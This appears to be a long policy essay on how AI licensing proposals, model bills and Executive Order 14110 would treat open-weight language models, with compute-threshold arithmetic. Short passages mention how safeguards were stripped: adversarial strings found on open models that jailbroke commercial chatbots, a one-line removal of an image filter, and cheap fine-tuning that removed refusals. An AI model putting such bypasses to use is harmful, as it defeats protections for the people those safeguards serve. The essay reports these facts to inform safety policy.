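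Other passages gave open developers more reason to worry. Because someone could take an open model just below the threshold and train it until it passed, the paper suggests minimal requirements for publishing models one or two orders of magnitude smaller, starting at 10²⁵ or 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 2 70B would still have been exempt, though only narrowly at 10²⁴, while Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, would have been covered at either level.

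The safety standards would matter more than the threshold. "Frontier AI Regulation" says developers should be able to withdraw a deployed model at short notice, for example by not publishing the model until doing so appears sufficiently safe. It reserves licences for future systems but says its standards would probably suit current ones too. Read literally, this brings back the duty to withdraw a model, which an open developer can't fulfil, and applies it with no threshold. The passage was probably meant as general good practice, and the paper expects a long consultation before any standard becomes law. Still, it makes much the same mistake as the Center for AI Safety, though in a far more careful document.

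They also sketch how a risk assessment could decide the terms of release. If assessors found severe risks extremely unlikely, even after later improvements to the model, frontier regulation would add no restrictions. If they found no severe risk but were still notably uncertain, the developer might have to keep the weights from high-risk parties and watch for new dangers, perhaps for twelve months. Publishing the weights makes them available to everyone, including those parties, so in practice an uncertain result would delay open release by about a year.

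The examples suggest that uncertain results would be common. A model that can answer only some high-school biology questions is in the unrestricted class, but an assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person, without having new ideas, is already in the uncertain class. If the standards covered open models, they would therefore have delayed the release of many useful ones. A year is a long time in this field, but a one-year delay is much easier to negotiate than a ban.

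### When publishing weights might be too risky

None of the second paper's 22 authors listed an AI developer as an employer, and they thanked Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI, for comments. Seger and colleagues hold that open release has so far brought substantial net benefits. They argue that the risks may outweigh these benefits for some highly capable models that are likely to appear soon, and that in those cases developers should keep the weights private, at least at first.

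Their main argument is that publication favors defenders less for language models than for ordinary software. With ordinary software, it tends to help defenders more than attackers, because attackers would find many of the flaws anyway, a patch usually repairs a flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch to users. Language models are harder to repair because nobody understands their workings well enough to remove one dangerous ability cleanly. Users may also not want the repair, since a safety update often removes something they value. For example, someone who uses an image generator to make nude art has a reason to keep the old version.

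Attackers gain a lot from having the weights. Deleting a single line of code disabled the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. The paper estimates that training Llama 2 70B cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million (Heim and Koessler's lower price implies about $600,000), while anyone can rent the hardware to run it for around $4 an hour. Researchers had also used two open models to find strings of characters that made GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude obey harmful requests, so publishing one model can expose weaknesses in others. This last example also supports openness, because outside researchers with access to weights found the flaw and made it public.

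Seger and colleagues call their conclusion about attack and defence tentative and expect the balance to differ between models. They then review the main benefits of publication and look for safer ways to obtain them.

| Benefit of publishing weights | Safer alternative | Weakness of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can look for faults | Outside auditors, release in stages, rewards for reporting faults | Developers may pick friendly auditors; an OpenAI reward scheme drew over 1,500 entries but few new discoveries |
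| Researchers and small firms can study and adapt the model | Special access through the developer's servers, or private downloads for vetted groups | The developer's permissions shape the research; studying a model's internal workings needs nearly full access |
| Control over AI spreads beyond a few companies | Citizens' assemblies, elected oversight boards, regulation | Laboratories or governments must agree to share power |

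These substitutes work reasonably well for a university laboratory, but they do little for a volunteer who fine-tunes models at home and would never get through a vetting process. They also require trust in the companies that many open developers trust least. The paper acknowledges part of this problem and suggests that an independent body could decide which researchers get access.

"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" also questions whether open weights spread power as widely as supporters claim. Training a leading model already cost $10 million to $100 million in computation, and the paper cites a projection of $1 billion to $10 billion in the coming years. Volunteers can adapt a published model but can't build its successor, and the company that published it can use their improvements in its own products for free. This is a good point about Meta, but it doesn't show that people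 would have more control without the weights.

The paper's recommendations to governments are less specific than its analysis. Under its proposals, governments would oversee open models and enforce safety measures "when stakes are sufficiently high". Possible means include liability for foreseeable harm, compulsory risk assessments, access for government auditors, licences and fines. The paper does not recommend a particular mix or set a compute threshold, and it includes a warning that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage.

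A critic could fairly say that Seger and colleagues would accept a licence requirement for releasing some future models, since they write that only regulation can enforce compliance before publication. They did not recommend banning open models. In a footnote, they say that they are neither claiming that existing models are too risky nor making a prediction about the next generation. Elsewhere they call it prudent to assume that the next generation could pose extreme risks. The two statements are compatible, since one can prepare for a danger without predicting it, but they leave developers unsure whether next year's open model would be acceptable.

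### Howard's essay and its date

Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI models and publishes free software for doing so. His essay was the first long reply to the frontier proposals from an open-source developer. It is dated 10 July 2023 and describes the quality of open models as of that month. The economics blog Marginal Revolution also quoted its abstract in July, in *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023). The essay's web address contains the date 2023-11-07, which presumably puts the day before the month and is one day off. Reading it as 7 November would wrongly place the essay just after President Biden's executive order of 30 October.

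The executive order therefore can't have provoked the essay. Howard was answering *Frontier AI Regulation* and the European Parliament's version of the AI Act, which he feared might effectively ban open general-purpose models. This fits the theory that licensing proposals created opposition, though he had already written about OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold GPT-2. He still supported rules for high-risk applications, compulsory disclosure, and safety checks before anyone connects AI to certain sensitive infrastructure.

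The two sides were also on good terms, and the opposition in this case didn't come from a refusal to listen. Howard's essay began as a deliberately hostile review of a draft that Leung and Anderljung had given him for that purpose. Shavit helped him strengthen his criticism of Shavit's own paper, and the paper's acknowledgements include Howard among those thanked for feedback.

Even so, Howard's account of the paper is harsher than its text. He presents licensing as the authors' proposal but leaves out their conditions. He says that their safety guarantees are incompatible with open frontier models, although in the sentence he quotes, they write only that it "may be prudent" to hold back dangerous capabilities until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible. He also claims that the compliance they want would require bombing data centres and watching every computer in the world. The paper contains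 nothing of the kind, and Howard should have labelled this as his own inference about what enforcement would take.

### Regulating use or development

Howard argues that the law should regulate the use of models rather than their development, and he took a similar position against California's SB 1047 in 2024. He argues that a model is a mathematical function that turns some numbers into others, and that developing one can't be harmful because it can't hurt anyone until somebody connects it to something. Courts don't generally blame the maker of a general-purpose tool for a customer's crime. If a DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, he thinks society should secure the printers, which would be much easier than controlling the world's computers.

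Anderljung and colleagues also want companies that synthesise DNA to screen their orders, but as a supplement to rules on developers, because rules on use restrain hospitals and banks much better than terrorists and hostile governments. They add that development and use are hard to separate in practice, since companies test models on paid workers and use them internally long before any public release.

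Howard's argument would also rule out laws against possessing smallpox, since a sealed vial doesn't hurt anyone. Few people would accept that, because a single misuse could do enormous damage. Whether any AI model is dangerous enough to justify similar controls is a question of fact. In 2023 none was, as the paper also concluded, so Howard's approach was the better one for the models that existed then.

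### Concentrated power

Howard's central objection is that safety rules would give very few people full access to the models. If AI stops improving, he says, the proposed rules would be unnecessary and somewhat unfair, but society could live with them. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, he argues, the outcome would depend on who has full access. Insiders can fine-tune a model, study its weights and use it to build the next one, while everyone else gets a restricted service such as ChatGPT. Licensing would widen this gap, because a newcomer would need permission before building a model as good as the best. The board that gave permission might become the most powerful group in the world. Howard also cites Kapoor and Narayanan's case against licensing, which includes the risk that a few companies would set the limits of acceptable speech.

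This is a strong argument partly because it accepts the safety groups' premise. Howard writes that the paper fails to address the problem. The published text does list centralised power, abuse by governments and industry capture of the regulator as possible side effects, though he worked from pre-release versions that may have lacked the passage. Its remedies are thin. Anderljung and colleagues suggest powers to prevent abuse of market dominance, support for wide access to low-risk systems, and limits on the influence of private interests. Competition law can lower the price of a service, but it wouldn't give outsiders the full model, which Howard thinks is what matters.

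Howard proposes giving everyone the full model, arguing that most people are not malicious and would use it to create and protect. That works only if open weights help defenders more than attackers, an assumption Seger and colleagues question. It would also equalise power less than he hopes, because someone running the model on one rented machine cannot match a company running it on a hundred thousand chips. Howard has identified a danger that supporters of licensing treated too lightly, but open weights would only partly address it.

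### Enforcement

Howard also thinks the rules would fail in practice. Anyone shut out could steal a model or train one for roughly $100 million, which hundreds of companies and most governments could afford. He argues that restrictions on computation would fail too, because models are trained on the same kind of chips that run computer games, and gamers could pool theirs over the internet, as volunteers had already done for scientific projects. To prevent that, governments would have to monitor personal computers. He quotes a paper on monitoring AI chips in which Shavit calls such surveillance highly unacceptable on ethical grounds.

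The volunteer gamers are the weakest part of Howard's argument at the threshold the paper suggests. By Heim and Koessler's figures, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 25,000 A100 chips for a year at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Gaming cards are slower, and the chips must constantly exchange results, which home internet connections carry far more slowly than the links inside a data centre. At the Center for AI Safety's threshold, which is a thousandth of that, the volunteer effort is entirely plausible. Howard's point about rich companies is correct but does less damage to the case for licensing, since an agency can find a company that spends $100 million on computation.

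It is harder to stop developers from moving abroad to avoid the rules, and Anderljung and colleagues list this among their uncertainties. They suggest applying the rules to any model people in a country can use, because companies want to serve large markets. This could work for a chatbot sold by subscription, but not for weights already on the internet.

They also acknowledge that their scheme relies partly on the assumption that dangerous models will stay expensive to train. If millions of people could afford to build one, they write, it might be better to regulate how people use such models and to defend against the dangerous uses, which is roughly Howard's policy. Because the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling, their reasoning implies that licensing could hold back any particular dangerous ability only for a limited time.

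## The Center for AI Policy's model bill and the Gladstone action plan

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group separate from the Center for AI Safety, wanted to write the details of licensing into a bill straight away, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had left them to a long consultation. The group introduced itself in August 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about advanced AI. It proposed a federal authority to monitor AI hardware and license frontier development, and strict liability for severe harm, so an injured person would not have to prove carelessness.

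Over the next two years the group changed its thresholds several times, mostly raising them. It made the first changes in the comments under the announcement, where people who built or used open models questioned the group's director.

### The launch definition

Under the first definition, a model counted as frontier AI if it met any of several criteria, including a score of 70 per cent on MMLU, more than a trillion tokens of training text, a parameter count (apparently 80 billion) and a training cost (apparently $10 million).

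The trillion-token trigger hurt the proposal most. One commenter listed Llama, MPT, Falcon, RedPajama, OpenLlama, Qwen and StarCoder, all open models trained on at least that much text, and concluded that the proposal would affect nearly every language model of the previous six months. A token count is a poor guide to a model's ability without the model's size. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP by the usual formula, less than half the Center for AI Safety's threshold, and would cost about $30,000 at Heim and Koessler's price.

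A commenter called Bleys pointed out that dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 already passed the MMLU trigger, which had looked higher. Another searched for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, found 3,276 results, and took the proposal to mean that the government would have to review each one. The same commenter expected image generators to be covered next and exaggerated in putting Stable Diffusion within a factor of ten of the token limit. The comment's own figures, 2 billion captions of slightly under 20 tokens each, come to less than 40 billion tokens for one pass through the data, which is at least a factor of 25 below the limit.

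### The director's explanation

Thomas Larsen, the group's executive director and a former AI safety researcher, replied that the group had deliberately set the MMLU trigger just above Llama 2's score of 68.9 per cent. He saw little point in regulating weaker models, because anyone who wanted one could use Llama 2 instead. He thought that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe, but he wanted the government to have legal power over any model that might.

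He also had a strategic reason. If governments ever halted frontier development worldwide, he expected that someone could still work towards human-level AI by building on the best open model, so he was reluctant to give up the power to stop that model from improving. He stated this much more frankly than the Center for AI Safety did in its comment to NTIA. The Center for AI Policy intended to hold open models at roughly their level at the time, though Larsen promised to exempt those already published and called withdrawing them intractable.

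A threshold chosen this way depends on what developers have already published, and only loosely on danger. Larsen accepted that better open models would probably appear before Congress passed anything, and that the group could then raise the threshold. By the same reasoning, it would have to raise the threshold again after each better open release, including releases from abroad, until a law took effect.

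Larsen made concessions in the thread. He dropped the trillion-token trigger and said the group would move to a tiered system whose lower tiers would only require reporting. He also described a fast track for models that met the definition but were clearly harmless, and stressed that the agency would have authority over all models that met the definition but would not restrict all of them.

The Center for AI Policy had said that its proposals would affect very few AI developers, which one critic called a lie. Larsen changed the sentence to say that only a few laboratories "and people working with their models" would be regulated. He said that most AI development concerns small systems such as image classifiers, self-driving cars and weather forecasts. A critic gave him credit for the change but replied that about 2,000 of the 15,000 AI preprints posted that year on the main preprint server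 concerned language models, and that people had downloaded the most popular Llama 2 weights more than 500,000 times. Larsen's original claim was true of AI development as a whole but not of the people reading his proposal.

### Objections that a better number would not meet

Some commenters objected to more than the threshold. 1a3orn, who later wrote the January 2024 essay against the safety groups' proposals, argued that an agency with authority over thousands of harmless models could scrutinise each one and become so unpopular that politicians would abolish it, or it could approve them all with little scrutiny. Either way, it would be poorly prepared to deal with the one application that mattered.

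Another commenter, who seemed to accept the danger, explained why a lenient fixed threshold would not stay effective. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP with current methods, and better algorithms halve the computation required every year. After ten years the requirement has fallen by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, and 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train the same model. The commenter recommended a threshold that halves each year, and wanted the group to admit that its rules would probably reach most people working with generative AI within five to ten years. I found no answer to this in the group's replies, and the objection may not have one.

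Commenters on the thread disagreed about where the hostility came from. Raemon, a regular on the site, thought that most of the critics did not believe in AI doom to begin with, and that their arguments about thresholds were really about whether a powerful regulator was needed at all. 1a3orn, another member of the community writing the week of the dispute, disagreed, saying that LessWrong had long included people who put the chance of doom at about 0.1 per cent and still thought the problem worth working on. In 1a3orn's view, the campaign for immediate regulation was driving these people away by playing down its drawbacks. Larsen had listed greater polarisation over AI among the ways his project might do harm, and said that some senior people he consulted were pessimistic about the project.

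### From the thread to the bill

In October 2023, Larsen (2023) sent a memo to the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. He asked for a register of advanced chips and a federal office that could pause dangerous projects in an emergency. He also proposed requiring companies to get a licence before developing or deploying a new frontier model. The memo does not mention open weights or set a threshold for which developers would need to apply.

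By January 2024 the group had moved to proposing a ban on the open release of models trained with more than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP or scoring above 85 per cent on MMLU, according to an interview included in 1a3orn's list. The compute threshold was about three and a half times the compute used to train Llama 2 70B. Falcon 180B, which was already in circulation, exceeded it, since training its 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

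The full text followed on 9 April, when the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) announced the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 as model legislation that members of Congress could adopt whole or in part. The bill would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill clause by clause in *RTFB* the same month. He writes a widely read newsletter on AI and favours strict rules for the most capable models, so he criticises the draft as a sympathetic reader.

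### Four tiers

The bill sorts AI systems by how much concern they cause.

| Tier | Initial definition | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low concern | Less than 10²⁴ FLOP in the final training run | None |
| 2, medium concern | At least 10²⁴ FLOP, without meeting the test for a higher tier | Register the training plan and test the model every month |
| 3, high concern | An ability that could pose a major security risk, or abilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits |
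| 4, extremely high concern | Left to the agency, within 12 months | Left to the agency, within 30 months |

Llama 2 70B, at 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, falls just inside the first tier. Meta published Llama 3 70B nine days after the announcement, and its 15 trillion training tokens put it at about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well into the second tier. Mowshowitz thought 10²⁴ was too low a threshold for imposing any duty.

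A Tier 2 developer would have to tell the agency who was training the model, where, for what purpose and with how much computation at most. It would also have to supply the model's final benchmark scores, which Mowshowitz found strange to request before training begins. If a monthly test showed a score of 80 per cent on any benchmark named in the bill, the model would count as high-concern, and the developer would have to stop training and report to the agency. Tier 2 therefore resembles a reporting rule, but a developer could become subject to licensing partway through an expensive training run.

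The agency could also move the boundaries, and it could tighten them more easily than relax them. It would review its thresholds for high concern every year and correct any that were inadequate, but it would have no duty to relax those that had become unnecessary. A court could not weaken a stricter definition without clear and convincing evidence that doing so was safe or that the agency had exceeded its powers. If Congress rejected a rule, the agency could issue it again after changing one important threshold or consequence by 20 per cent. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank sympathetic to new technology, singled out these provisions and called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had ever read. Mowshowitz defended much of the section but agreed that the 20 per cent rule should be removed.

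Because the agency could tighten the draft's thresholds, a small developer training a model in Tier 1 could not rely on still being in that tier two years later. An agency unable to tighten its thresholds as algorithms improved would soon be useless, but that does not explain why relaxing them should be harder than tightening them.

### Permits and scores

A Tier 3 developer would need separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment. The hardware permit would cover one collection of machines, and the training permit would cover one system with the features the developer declared in advance. The weights permit would allow its holder to possess one set of weights. The deployment permit would cover the final version of a model and a particular group of users, and a substantial change to either would require a new application.

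Existing systems are exempt. Specialised products such as self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting and search engines have a fast-track form of less than two pages. Mowshowitz agreed with most of the list but doubted that image generators belonged on it, and thought a model's underlying abilities should matter more than its stated use.

Three officials chosen at random, whom the bill calls AI Judges, would decide each application, normally within 60 days. They would score it against published criteria, which for training include a theory predicting how the model's abilities will develop, a fixed budget of computation, and protection against the model escaping. The agency could demand outside audits, insurance or limits on computation. A rejected applicant could appeal to a board and then to the courts.

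The bill does not say what score is enough. It also lets officials consider an applicant's resources, abilities and reputation, so a company could meet every technical condition and still be refused. Mowshowitz, who accepts that a regulator needs room for judgement, worried that the government could use this discretion to shut out newcomers or people it disliked, and gave Elon Musk as an example. For a start-up this is probably a worse problem than the paperwork, because it would have to raise the money for a large run before knowing whether it could use the result, and investors would reasonably prefer a company that the agency already trusted. Howard had predicted in 2023 that licensing would favour the incumbents, and the reputation clause supports that prediction better than anything else in the proposals so far.

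### Liability, crimes and emergencies

The bill imposes a duty of care on developers, as well as strict liability with an exception for honest error. Liability is joint and several, so a victim can collect the full amount from any one responsible party. Developers expressly cannot defend themselves by arguing that they published the model as open source or that nobody could have foreseen its misbehaviour. If a stranger fine-tuned a published model and caused a disaster with it, the victims would naturally pursue the original developer, who is easier to find and has more money.

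Serious offences carry 10 to 25 years in prison. They include defying an emergency order, training a model after the agency has refused permission, and knowingly lying in an application. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit is a lesser offence, carrying six months to a year. Mowshowitz thought the long sentences acceptable because the offences require knowledge or open defiance. He also noticed that a developer who never applied would face a lighter penalty than one who applied, was refused and trained the model anyway.

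The lesser offence would worry volunteers. Fine-tuning is a way of improving a model, so a hobbyist who fine-tuned a Tier 3 model at home without a permit would seem to be committing a crime. 1a3orn's word "criminalized" was an overstatement in January, but by April it accurately described the Center for AI Policy's bill, though only for models in the upper tiers.

The president could declare an AI emergency lasting up to a year, or longer with Congress's approval. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize weights, restrict access to hardware or halt frontier development. Mowshowitz disliked emergency powers in general but could not think of another way to stop a system that was about to do serious harm.

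### Llama 3.1 405B under the bill

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and called it the first frontier-level open-source model. Three days later, the Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) applied the group's own bill to the model. At 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have required registration and basic benchmark tests, but it was below the 10²⁶ FLOP at which the group said a full licence application would become necessary.

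This fits the tiers if 10²⁶ FLOP is the compute test for Tier 3. Developers would then have no duties for a training run below 10²⁴ FLOP, would have to register and test for a run between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶, and would need permits for a larger one. Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times the first threshold and a little over a third of the second. On this reading, Meta could have trained and published the strongest open model of its day without permission. The launch definition, by contrast, would have put the same model under a licensing authority on its MMLU score alone.

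But besides models that meet the compute threshold, Tier 3 covers models with abilities at or very near the frontier, which is almost exactly how Meta advertised this one. A Tier 2 model also moves up if it scores 80 per cent on a listed benchmark. Meta reported about 87 per cent on MMLU, so if the list included MMLU or an exam of similar difficulty, the company would have had to stop partway through training and apply for permits. The group mentioned only the compute threshold in its statement. Its lenient reading may be what the drafters intended, but a cautious lawyer at Meta would not have relied on it.

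The rest of the statement is about testing, and the group had a good point. Meta had checked whether the model would help with catastrophic acts, but apparently only on the version it had trained to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers had removed the same kind of safeguards from Llama 2 for about $200. The group argued that Meta should have tested the model without its safeguards, since anyone could remove them once the model was published. The monthly benchmark tests in Tier 2 would not obviously have fixed this, because a general exam doesn't measure what a model will do for an attacker who has fine-tuned it. A narrower law requiring developers to test models with the safeguards removed would have addressed the complaint better, and an open developer could have complied with it.

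The group urged Meta to test more thoroughly and Congress to set minimum standards, but it did not say that the government should have blocked the release.

### Whether an open model could get a permit

Mowshowitz argued that a Tier 3 model with open weights could never pass, whatever the drafters said. Most of his argument rests on the criteria for a deployment permit. The officials would consider:

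- evidence that the model is robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend;
- a plan for tracing its use;
- a plan for keeping it out of countries without adequate AI safety laws;
- a plan for preventing later modifications, such as fine-tuning, from making it more dangerous;
- a plan for monitoring it and shutting it down;
- the danger that it could speed up AI research, or survive and spread by itself;
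- the danger of direct catastrophes such as biological weapons.

A developer who publishes weights cannot satisfy the four criteria about tracing, geography, modification and shutdown. They also cannot satisfy the first, because users can train the alignment away. Mowshowitz counted eight considerations, treating AI research and self-replication as separate, and concluded that an open model fails five. He wrote that if the law meant anything, open weights at this level had to be illegal.

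The bill's clause on open-source systems suggests that some applicants could succeed. It requires officials to weigh fairly both the risk that nobody can withdraw an open model and the benefits of voluntary, collaborative and transparent development, and it forbids automatic decisions. Elsewhere the bill exempts open-source applicants from fees, which would be pointless if all of them were bound to be rejected. Mowshowitz laughed at the clause, but a court would probably take it seriously, since judges try not to read a provision in a way that leaves it with no effect.

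His count also assumes that the criteria set a passing threshold, but the bill has none. A model can be placed in Tier 3 merely because it is near the frontier and nobody yet understands its risks. If thorough testing, including testing after hostile fine-tuning, then shows that the model gives no real help with weapons and cannot spread by itself, it would do well on the last two criteria, the ones that concern actual harm. An official could reasonably decide that tracing and shutdown matter little for a harmless model. The deployment criteria therefore make refusal likely but do not require it.

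The permit to hold weights is a bigger obstacle. One of its criteria is whether the applicant limits access to people who have their own permits, and publishing the weights gives everyone access. Even if officials overlooked that, each person who downloaded the model would seemingly need a separate permit to possess it and would risk prosecution for using it without one. The agency might have solved this by rule, for instance with a general permit for approved open models, but the provisions Mowshowitz describes don't create one. His conclusion is therefore about right for Tier 3, although the permit requirement supports it better than the scoring does.

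He expected leading advocates of open weights to oppose the law whatever the drafters conceded. The open-source clause was a poor compromise anyway. Supporters of restriction could see that it contradicted the rest of the scheme, and an open developer could only hope that three randomly chosen officials would give the clause more weight than five failed criteria.

### The prior-restraint objection

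Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint is a government order or licensing system that stops people from publishing something, rather than punishing them afterwards. American courts almost always reject it when it applies to speech.

The objection had already come up in the LessWrong thread. A critic doubted that the federal government could regulate unreleased models. A supporter cited the regulation of drugs and weapons, and the very broad power that courts allow Congress over interstate commerce. The critic's side replied that this power does not permit prior restraint on speech, which is correct as far as it goes. The regulation of drugs and weapons shows that Congress can license dangerous products, but it doesn't settle whether publishing model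 weights is more like selling a product or printing a book.

There is some precedent for treating model weights as protected speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the US government's export licensing of encryption software, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that it was a prior restraint on his source code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. Model weights are a weaker candidate for protection than source code, since programmers read code to learn from one another and nobody can read billions of parameters that way. The free-speech objection also applies much more strongly to requiring permission to publish weights than to requiring a permit for a warehouse full of chips.

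Mowshowitz replied that he had guessed the critic came from Cato or a similar organisation, and that people who call every bill unconstitutional don't help anyone tell which ones really are. This is a fair complaint about Cato's usefulness as a guide, but it does not rebut Duffield's legal claim.

The drafters seem to have expected legal challenges. The bill calls for judges who find a provision unconstitutional to amend it, rather than strike it out as they normally would, so that it reduces security risks as far as the Constitution allows. It also says that even a short interruption in enforcement could permit catastrophic harm. Critics read this as a claim that AI was too frightening for constitutional review, and the wording made it easier to portray the group as extreme. Mowshowitz thought the provision sensible on reflection, though he was unsure whether Congress can legally give judges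 that job.

### The Gladstone action plan

The Center for AI Policy linked its bill to an action plan on the risks of advanced AI that the State Department had commissioned from Gladstone AI, a small American company that advises the government. The plan came out in early 2024. The Center's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a web page dated 11 March, describes it as a 284-page report for which Gladstone consulted more than 45 government offices, non-profits and AI laboratories. The Center presented its bill as corresponding to the plan's fourth "line of effort", one of the groups into which Gladstone had sorted its recommendations.

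The Center for AI Policy called the Gladstone plan comprehensive and thoughtful and said it was proud to be working alongside Gladstone, but that it did not necessarily agree with every suggestion. The plan overlaps in purpose with the Center's bill, which covers permits, hardware monitoring, liability and a dedicated federal office. However, the bill's thresholds of 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP cannot be assumed to be Gladstone's, and the Center cannot be assumed to support any recommendation Gladstone made about publishing weights.

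Neither the Center for AI Policy's model bill nor the Gladstone action plan became law. The State Department commissioned the plan, but that did not make a consultant's advice government policy. Still, the plan's overlap with the bill may have made the bill look more threatening than a draft by a small new advocacy group otherwise would. An open-source developer who heard that the government had paid for a plan, and that a bill with prison sentences matched part of it, could easily have thought that licensing was close.

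### The 2025 bill

The group proposed another bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, on 29 April 2025. The Center for AI Policy (2025) described it as covering only the largest general-purpose systems and exempting developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. Independent auditors would have to confirm that a developer's safeguards against catastrophe were adequate, and a federal office would review their findings before issuing a deployment permit. The bill kept liability, emergency powers and security standards for data centres, and added compensation for innocent parties harmed by an emergency order.

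At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, a billion dollars would pay for about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, fourteen times the level at which the group had wanted full licensing a year earlier. Unlike a fixed FLOP threshold, a threshold in dollars would correspond to more FLOP as computation became cheaper, so small developers would stay exempt. But a dangerous ability may eventually become cheap enough to fall below the threshold, which is the problem the commenter on LessWrong had described in 2023.

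How the change would have affected Meta is less clear. The final run for Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $27 million at the same price, far below the limit. But the group's summary exempts developers based on their training spending, and a company of Meta's size could spend more than a billion dollars across all its models. If the test applies to the company's total, Meta would need permits for its strongest models, while a university or volunteer group would remain free to train and publish what it could afford.

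This version addressed the main complaint from the launch thread twenty months earlier, that the rules would catch people who could not be building anything catastrophic. It still required permission to deploy the largest models. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) called the bill relatively ambitious compared with what Congress was then discussing, but also something like the minimum needed for "a reasonable shot at survival". The group offered to help any office that wanted to adopt a single part of it, with or without credit.

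## Executive Order 14110 and the federal consultation on open weights

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, five months before the Center for AI Policy published its model bill. The order's main threshold was 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Center later wanted to require a full licence application, but companies above it only had to send the government information. Developers who mainly objected to asking for permission should have minded this rule much less than a licence. The rule pleased some of the researchers who had argued against licensing, but within four days a group of investors, founders and scientists wrote to the president to protest.

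### What the order required

Most of the 20,000-word order instructs federal agencies to write guidelines and reports, on subjects from medical AI to visas for engineers. The duties on AI developers rest on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) sets four triggers for these duties.

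| Trigger | Who had to report | What they had to report |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Companies | Training plans, ownership of the weights, security measures, safety test results |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³ operations | Companies | The same |
| A cluster in one data centre able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second | Any owner, including individuals | Its location and total computing power |
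| A foreign customer renting American computers to train a model above 10²⁶ operations | Cloud providers, once the Commerce Department had made rules | The customer's identity and the training run |

The safety tests were red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find out what harm it can do. Until the government had written standards for such tests, a company had to report any it had already done on biological weapons, hacking and self-replication, but it did not have to run any. In *Reactions to the Executive Order* (2023), Mowshowitz worried that the rule might discourage testing, though he also thought that an empty report would look bad enough to push companies to test.

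When the order was issued, no developer of open weights had trained a language model above its reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Falcon 180B had used about 4 per cent of that amount, and Llama 3.1 405B, released nine months after the order, used 38 per cent. Hammond, who had asked that summer for a threshold at GPT-4's level, pointed out that no company had yet trained a model above the order's threshold and that, on the forecasts of the time, the rule might not affect anyone until after 2025. He welcomed the government's choice of a compute threshold, which he called the light-touch approach.

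The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, the same figure the Center for AI Safety had suggested for AI in general. A run of that size costs about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's price, so many laboratories could have afforded one. However, only companies had to report models, so a university apparently had nothing to file unless it owned a very large cluster. Katie Link, who worked on biology and medicine at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, still feared for open science. She also doubted the benefit, because she thought the hardest part of making a biological weapon is the laboratory work, which is slow, expensive and unpredictable however good the design. Mowshowitz replied that a project unable to afford the precautions could not be worth much. That is a harsh test for academic biology, but he was right that registering a model costs little.

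The cluster threshold matches the main one fairly well. A cluster at exactly 10²⁰ operations per second would need

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds

to reach 10²⁶ operations, which is just under twelve days. At a realistic 40 per cent of peak speed it would take about a month. Suhail Doshi, who founded the image-generation company Playground AI and strongly opposed the order, worked out that such a cluster meant about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips doing 16-bit arithmetic. A hobbyist with a few graphics cards, or a university with a few hundred, was nowhere near it.

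One critic in Mowshowitz's collection read the order as essentially a ban on fully open models above 10 billion parameters, because companies had to report how they protected their weights. But the order required companies only to describe their security measures, not to have any. Mowshowitz answered that an open developer could comply by sending an email explaining that it had put the weights on a file-sharing network.

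### What the order left for later

Critics had more reason to worry about the parts of the order that did not yet impose any requirements. The Commerce Department could replace the thresholds with its own technical conditions and was to update them regularly. It would have had to stay roughly within the order's broad definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covers general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that could easily be modified to do so. Examples of these tasks include substantially helping non-experts make biological weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception.

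A model could meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model even if its developer had added safeguards. The definition included models that could be easily modified to perform dangerous tasks, which closely fits open weights because anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune the safeguards away. Llama 2 70B and both large Falcon models had enough parameters, but whether they met the definition also depended on how dangerous they could become, and nobody had shown in 2023 that they could seriously help with a weapon.

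The order also gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to report on models that might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The department was to recommend ways to regulate or oversee the models' "training, deployment, publication, or use", and publication presumably includes publishing weights.

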